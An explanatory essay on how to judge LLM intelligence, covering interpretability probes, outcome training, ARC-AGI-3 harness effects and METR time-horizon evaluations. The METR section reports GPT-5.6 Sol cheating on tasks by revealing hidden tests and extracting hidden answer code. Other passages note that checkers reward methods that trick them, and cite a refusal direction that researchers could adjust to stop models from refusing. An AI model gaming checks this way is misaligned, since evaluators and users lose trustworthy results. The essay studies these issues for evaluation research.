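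Gilestro compares the sceptic's "real intelligence" to an invisible essence that makes no observable difference. The comparison doesn't fit Block's objection to his own machine, because anyone who opened the machine would find a list of conversations. Yet one of Gilestro's tests for the trap is whether the conclusion follows from what the entity is, and he says that failing this test is enough for a diagnosis. Applied strictly, the test implies that someone who opens the machine, finds the list and decides that the machine isn't intelligent has fallen into the trap, which can't be right. Gilestro dismisses Block's machine because nobody could build it, but this doesn't answer the claim that behaviour alone can't define intelligence. However, Block has a problem when the system is an LLM and not a list, because he is vague about "richness" and gives no test for whether an LLM is rich enough.

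Gilestro defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals flexibly in many environments, and asks anyone who would add a requirement to say what it is and why it belongs to intelligence. He accepts that sceptics can reasonably doubt whether LLMs have goals of their own, or whether high benchmark scores measure the right thing, as long as some evidence could settle the matter. He says that his strongest claims concern LLMs with tools, memory and feedback, and that very few of those claims apply to base models. His argument works well against people who refuse to consider evidence, but it is less useful to someone who accepts the evidence and wants to know how intelligent a particular model is.

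### A board inside an Othello model

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues looked for evidence of this kind in a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players place discs and flip their opponent's, so the legal moves depend on the whole board position, which the lists did not show.

The researchers trained a second, simpler network, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was accurate, so the activity contained information about the board. They then changed the activity to represent a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new position. This second step matters because a probe can find information that the model never uses. Similarly, we could estimate roughly how hard a laptop's processor is working from a thermometer reading, even though the program it is running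 might never use that reading.

Gilestro recounts that later probes found representations of piece positions in a chess model trained on written moves, and of the latitudes and longitudes of cities in Llama 2. These results rule out the view that such models contain only statistics about which words occur together, but they do not show how broadly a model can use what it represents.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by giving Othello models a new task. They randomly assigned a 0 or a 1 to each board position, trained a model further on a few examples, and checked its predictions for other games. If the model relies on the board position, two games that reach the same position should get the same answer, and games that reach different positions should often get different answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a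 transformer already trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 on the first requirement and 0.62 on the second. A network trained on the new task from scratch scored 0.71 and 0.84. So the transformer's earlier training had not helped it base its answers on the board position.

The models tended to treat different positions as the same when they allowed exactly the same moves. When the researchers trained one model to draw the board, it often got squares wrong but drew a board with the correct set of legal moves. These errors suggest that the models learned only enough of the board to work out which moves are legal, because next-token training rewards them for knowing that.

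### Orbits without gravity

In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues tried to find out whether a model that predicts planets has learned physics. Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those shapes with a law of gravitation, which also applies to falling apples and tides:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

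The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of the planets and the sun in 10 million simulated solar systems, recorded at regular intervals. On new solar systems, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

They then gave it some further training to predict forces. For our own solar system, they showed it 1 per cent of the true forces, and its predictions for the rest were poor. For a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, they used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. When they applied the program to the model's predictions for five different samples of solar systems, it found five different laws, including

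F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which is nonsense as physics. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

The comparison is not entirely fair. The path of a light planet around a heavy sun barely depends on the planet's mass, but the force on the planet does, so even a good physicist couldn't calculate the force from the path alone. The comparison model was given the masses. Still, the missing masses don't easily explain why three of the five formulas leave out the distance.

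The transformer seems to have learned something closer to Kepler's method than to Newton's. It predicted well, but that success did not carry over to a closely related question. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, says the reason for this failure remained unclear and tries to find it. The network's design may be part of the reason, since Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network, with Newton's laws of motion built in, that did recover the law of gravitation from orbital data.

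The result shows that an observer can't infer from accurate predictions that a system has learned the underlying law. It doesn't show that LLMs fail in the same way, because the transformer was small and trained only on coordinates. It also doesn't conflict with Richens and colleagues' theorem that capable agents must contain a predictive model, because the transformer had never pursued any goals.

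### Tracing the steps in Claude

Studying a full-size LLM is harder because nobody knows in advance what to look for. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers used circuit tracing to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for parts of the network out of "features" that a person can often interpret, such as one that is active when the text concerns Texas. For a given prompt, they drew a diagram of which features influenced which others, and checked the diagram by turning features up or down in the original model.

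When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then used them to reach Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered Sacramento. So it had combined two facts rather than simply memorizing the answer. *J-Space* (2026), an article about such attempts to interpret a model's internal workings, also lists planning in poetry and circuits that work across languages among the study's findings. In the poetry example, the model chose a rhyme before it wrote the line leading up to it.

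Asking a model how it works is not a good substitute for examining its internals. When Claude added 36 and 59, one path in the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the carry-the-one method taught in school.

The researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the diagrams captured only part of what the model did, and a person might need hours to understand the diagram for a short prompt.

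### What a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the part of Claude's internal activity that it can put into words (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). They started from a theory of the human brain in which most processing is automatic and only a small part enters a shared "workspace". People can describe what is in the workspace, hold it in mind and reason with it.

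The researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures how a piece of internal activity affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. If strengthening a certain pattern usually makes the word "spider" more likely later on, the lens shows "spider" when that pattern appears, even if the model is about to write a different word. The researchers call the set of patterns found this way the J-space and argue that it has the main properties of a workspace.

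In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, place the J-space in a band of layers in the middle of the network. They add that the paper was still changing, partly in response to their questions, while they discussed it with one of its authors. Anthropic invited the commentary, according to its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The commentary is useful expert criticism, but it does not independently replicate the experiments.

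Whether Claude is conscious is a separate question from whether it is intelligent. The claim that matters for intelligence is that a model holds concepts in a form it can use for several purposes, which one would not expect from a set of unrelated tricks. However, the lens finds only what the model could put into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the rest of the model's processing to the automatic processes, such as control of posture and breathing, that make up most of what the human brain does.

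### An example without a theory

The findings so far weaken the claim that LLMs have the wrong kind of internals, though they don't refute it for every model and task. They do less to answer the objection that LLMs are an unexplained example.

People chewed willow bark to relieve pain for centuries without knowing how it worked. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane found that aspirin, a related drug, stops the body from making certain substances that cause pain. Some of these substances also protect the stomach, so his finding helped explain why aspirin can cause stomach bleeding, and other researchers used the finding to look for drugs that would not. Willow bark was a good example of a painkiller before anyone understood how it worked, but people could not have learned these things from the bark alone.

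As an example of intelligence, an unexplained LLM has the same limits. We can see that it solves a problem, but we don't know why it succeeds, when it will fail, or what a more intelligent system would do differently.

Interpretability researchers can now answer the first two questions in some cases. They have worked out nearly the whole algorithm for a few small networks and narrow tasks, such as clock arithmetic. For LLMs, they can explain parts of particular behaviours. Some of these explanations also let them change what a model does. Gilestro cites a 2024 study by Andy Arditi and colleagues, who found a single direction in the internal activity of each of 13 chat models that they could adjust to make the model refuse requests or stop it from refusing.

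There is no accepted figure for how much of an LLM's behaviour all this explains. The circuit-tracing study's success on a quarter of its prompts doesn't provide one, because the researchers chose the prompts and only partly explained even the successful ones. Calculating a percentage would also require a way to count behaviours, and it isn't obvious whether writing a novel should count once or thousands of times. But researchers can't yet explain from a current LLM's internals why a long piece of its work succeeded, and they usually can't use those internals to predict which new tasks it will fail.

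Even a complete explanation would not answer the third question. Suppose we understood every step in two models and found that one looks further ahead while the other stores more facts. To say which is more intelligent, we would still have to decide what looking ahead and storing facts are good for.

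## Testing goal achievement directly

Under the goal-based definition, looking further ahead or storing more facts makes a system more intelligent only if it helps the system achieve goals. Developers now train LLMs partly on whether they achieve certain goals, and testers measure goal achievement in games, programming tasks and research projects.

### One step of outcome training

Outcome training makes successful attempts more probable. Suppose a model has two methods for solving some kind of equation. It uses method A, which always works, 20 per cent of the time, and otherwise uses method B, which never works. Outcome training would make it use A more often.

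In ten attempts, the model uses A twice. A program that checks the answers gives those two attempts a reward of 1 and the other eight a reward of 0, for an average of 0.2. The training software then subtracts the average from each reward. The successful attempts end up with +0.8, so training raises the probability of the tokens in them. The failures end up with −0.2, so training lowers the probability of theirs. In this simple case, a standard update changes the odds of choosing A as follows:

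ln(new odds) = ln(old odds) + s p(1 − p)

Here p is the current probability of A, and s is the size of the step. With s = 5, one step raises p from 20 to 36 per cent. Two more steps raise it to 64 and then 85 per cent, if each batch contains the expected share of successes.

If the model used A only once in a million attempts, all ten attempts would almost certainly fail. Every reward would then equal the average, so the model would learn nothing. Patel expects next-token training to solve this problem.

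The checker also rewards anything that passes, so if the model had a third method that tricked the checker, training would strengthen it just as quickly as A.

### New abilities or old ones?

Yue and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the outcome training methods of the time only made models more reliable at what their base models could already do. If so, the models had already gained those abilities from next-token prediction.

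Each model's score was the number of problems it solved at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90 per cent but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 16 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts at each, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only one.

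Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' chains of reasoning. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, training a model on a more capable model's solutions did add new patterns of reasoning.

Counting successes over many attempts can overstate the base model's ability, though. If the answer to a problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 23 per cent chance of finding it within 256 attempts. A base model also gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so saying that it could have produced a given answer means little without a limit on the number of attempts.

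*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) defends the opposite conclusion for training that follows a curriculum, which usually means starting with easier problems. To see how this could work, suppose a problem requires three steps and the model gets each right 1 per cent of the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts, too rarely to learn from. But if it first practises each step on easier problems until it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, its chance of solving the hard problem rises to 73 per cent. Even if the base model already had all the ingredients, this training could still add a capacity, just as a student who knows the rules of algebra gains one by learning to prove theorems.

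The dispute matters more for deciding which kind of training produced the model's abilities than for deciding how intelligent the trained model is. A base model that finds the right answer once in 256 attempts, but can't identify it, will rarely achieve its goal. With a harness that can check all 256 attempts and keep the one that works, the combined system may do well.

### Games without instructions

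ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, turn-based puzzle games from ARC Prize, whose tests grew out of Chollet's work on measuring intelligence. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to explore, work out what counts as winning, predict the effects of actions and plan a solution. The game itself determines whether the player has completed a level.

The score also depends on how many actions the player needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. A score of 100 per cent is therefore better than an average person's result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

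In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing memory. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model with OpenAI's features used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than systems that eventually solved the games.

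Astra wrote notes about objects, coordinates and rules in a shorthand it invented for each game. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze with guards, added programs for combat and for the guards' movements, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened. Astra appears to have used a world model, as Richens and colleagues' theorem would lead one to expect of a system that achieves long and varied goals.

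These results are much better evidence of goal achievement than a conversation, because the model has to act in an environment that responds. But the games have fixed rules and definite endings, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. Counting actions also doesn't account for anything the model learned before the game, and Chollet wanted a measure of intelligence to take that kind of advantage into account.

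### Does the harness count?

The two harnesses gave Astra very different scores, especially when the developers' setting for reasoning effort was low.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness, % | With OpenAI's features, % |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

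OpenAI had already studied the effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

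The goal-based definition measures the whole set-up, including the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness.

A system can play superb chess with almost no contribution from its LLM if the harness contains Stockfish and the LLM only passes on its moves. OpenAI's memory features, by contrast, contain no information about the games. A person who forgot their own reasoning after every move would also play badly, and the human testers kept their memories. The features therefore probably make the comparison between Astra and people fairer, although they also suit the way OpenAI trains its models.

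The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. With that harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7, so Astra's improvement didn't come only from the new memory features. Many reports, including one by TNW, instead compared Sol's 7.8 per cent with Astra's 99.9. TNW later pointed out that the two figures came from different tests.

Strands Agents, a project that develops an open-source harness, claims that its software raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent. Someone would have to check whether the harness contains anything designed for these games to know what the result shows about Opus.

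Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on the version of the test with its provider's features. If so, that version can't show whether later models are better, and the standard version may now be more informative. Faisal also reports that the winner of a competition for offline systems scored 72.56 per cent.

### Longer tasks and cheating

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It pays professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. A model then attempts the same tasks, usually six times each. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed on half of its attempts.

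The prediction comes from fitting a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model completes 89 per cent of one-hour tasks, 80 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 32-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works on them.

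A single time horizon can hide large differences in a model's success on tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Programs check most of the results, and people review the runs that look like cheating. In June 2026 this review greatly affected the result for GPT-5.6 Sol. On one task, the model had included code in its early submissions to reveal hidden tests, and on another it had extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) gives three estimates in its report on the model.

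| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours (95 per cent interval: 5 to 40) |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. Its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR judged from other evidence, including benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

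The three estimates differ partly because they use different goals. Cheating achieves the goal if the goal is to pass the tests, but not if it is to produce the program the user wants. Legg and Hutter's formula would count cheating as success in the first case because the formula counts only reward. Counting cheating as failure may still underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks if it had been unable to cheat. Improving the checker would give a clearer answer than choosing among the three estimates.

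### Having an ability and using it

A model may fail at a task it is able to do. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how fully models use the abilities they have.

They gave models tasks with blocks, such as building a tall tower. A model might have to measure the blocks, work out which ones to combine and then carry out its plan. Everitt and colleagues first tested the model on these smaller jobs separately, then calculated how well it should be able to do on the whole task. Goal-directedness is roughly

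(actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

Suppose random moves produce a tower 10 centimetres high, and a model has the abilities to build one 50 centimetres high. If it builds a 40-centimetre tower, its goal-directedness is 0.75. A less able model that builds a 30-centimetre tower, the highest it can manage, gets 1.

Most of the models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were not fully goal-directed. Their goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from their performance, so goal-directedness wasn't just another measure of ability. Instructions meant to motivate the models had only a moderate effect.

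The block tasks have a clear goal and an objective result, but they cover a very narrow range of environments, and developers have since replaced the models tested. The study still shows why separate tests of knowledge and reasoning can't replace a test of the whole task. The models worked toward a goal but often didn't use all their abilities, so they only partly fit Sutton's claim that an LLM has no goal.

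### Work that is hard to check

Scientific research has a less definite goal than building a tower, because a project can run without errors and still fail to answer its question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results.

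So the agents could build and run experiments, but they did not achieve the goal of producing good research. Someone who checked only for working code and a finished paper would have missed this. The authors knew the questions well, unlike hurried raters, but they may have favoured their own approach. Two projects are also too few to estimate how often agents fail this way.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports similar findings. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.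 The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, also from November, gives figures for real work inside the company. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on those that take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for running models.

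These figures suggest a 50 per cent horizon of at most a few hours, much shorter than METR's estimates for models released before October. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate what AI systems can do at work because their designers choose tasks that a program can mark. This is plausible, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. But the two kinds of horizon aren't directly comparable. METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who already knows it would usually finish sooner. A task that METR counts as eight hours might therefore take an employee who knows the project three.

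Some tests of professional work make it harder to pass with text that only looks right. In one set of legal assignments, a submission with a serious factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, passed more than twice as often as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The comparison comes from the company selling the model, but the scoring rule is a good way to distinguish useful legal documents from merely convincing ones.

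### A battery of human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) offer a rival operational definition of artificial general intelligence as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They measure this using ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human cognition, weighted equally. These include knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, visual processing and several kinds of memory. On this measure, GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 about 57 per cent.

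Scoring models on a weighted list of abilities is more useful than defining intelligence as whatever LLMs display, because it identifies particular weaknesses. For example, GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. This method is also easier to apply than Legg and Hutter's formula, since the list is short and the weight given to each ability is public.

However, most of the tests measure abilities that help people achieve goals, not whether a system achieves them. An AI system may have these abilities and still not achieve the goals, as Everitt and colleagues found. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would also object to the human standard. They point out that apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, and that people have very limited working memory compared with machines. Giving ten human abilities equal weight is a convention, and a different list could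 produce a different ranking.

Hendrycks and colleagues also answer the harness question differently from OpenAI. They regard a very long record of past messages as a workaround that can hide a model's inability to form lasting memories. That concern is reasonable if the aim is to compare a network with a human mind, but a good set of notes may be enough if the aim is to find out whether a system can finish a job.

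### How wide is the range?

Each of these tests covers only a small part of the "wide range of environments" in the goal-based definition. ARC-AGI-3 has many unfamiliar games but only one format. METR's tasks involve realistic work, but mostly with software. The research projects in Kirgis and colleagues' study were more open-ended, but there were only two.

The same model can get a different result when the tasks change. In January 2026, METR introduced a larger set of tasks and new software for running them. METR (2026) reports that its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. GPT-5's estimate was still higher because the gap between the two models was larger than these changes, but changes of this size would matter when comparing models with similar estimates.

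METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the time horizons themselves differed. It expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If a model has a horizon of ten hours in programming and six minutes in some other job, the average depends mostly on how many tasks of each kind the tester chose. Reporting the fields separately would be more useful to an employer, and the tester wouldn't have to decide how much each one matters to intelligence.

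The largest gap in these tests is goals that involve other people or take a long time to achieve. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most jobs involve colleagues, customers and objectives that no program can score. A research group's choice of direction, for example, may take years to show results. A test that long is hard to run many times, which also makes it hard for developers to use in outcome training.
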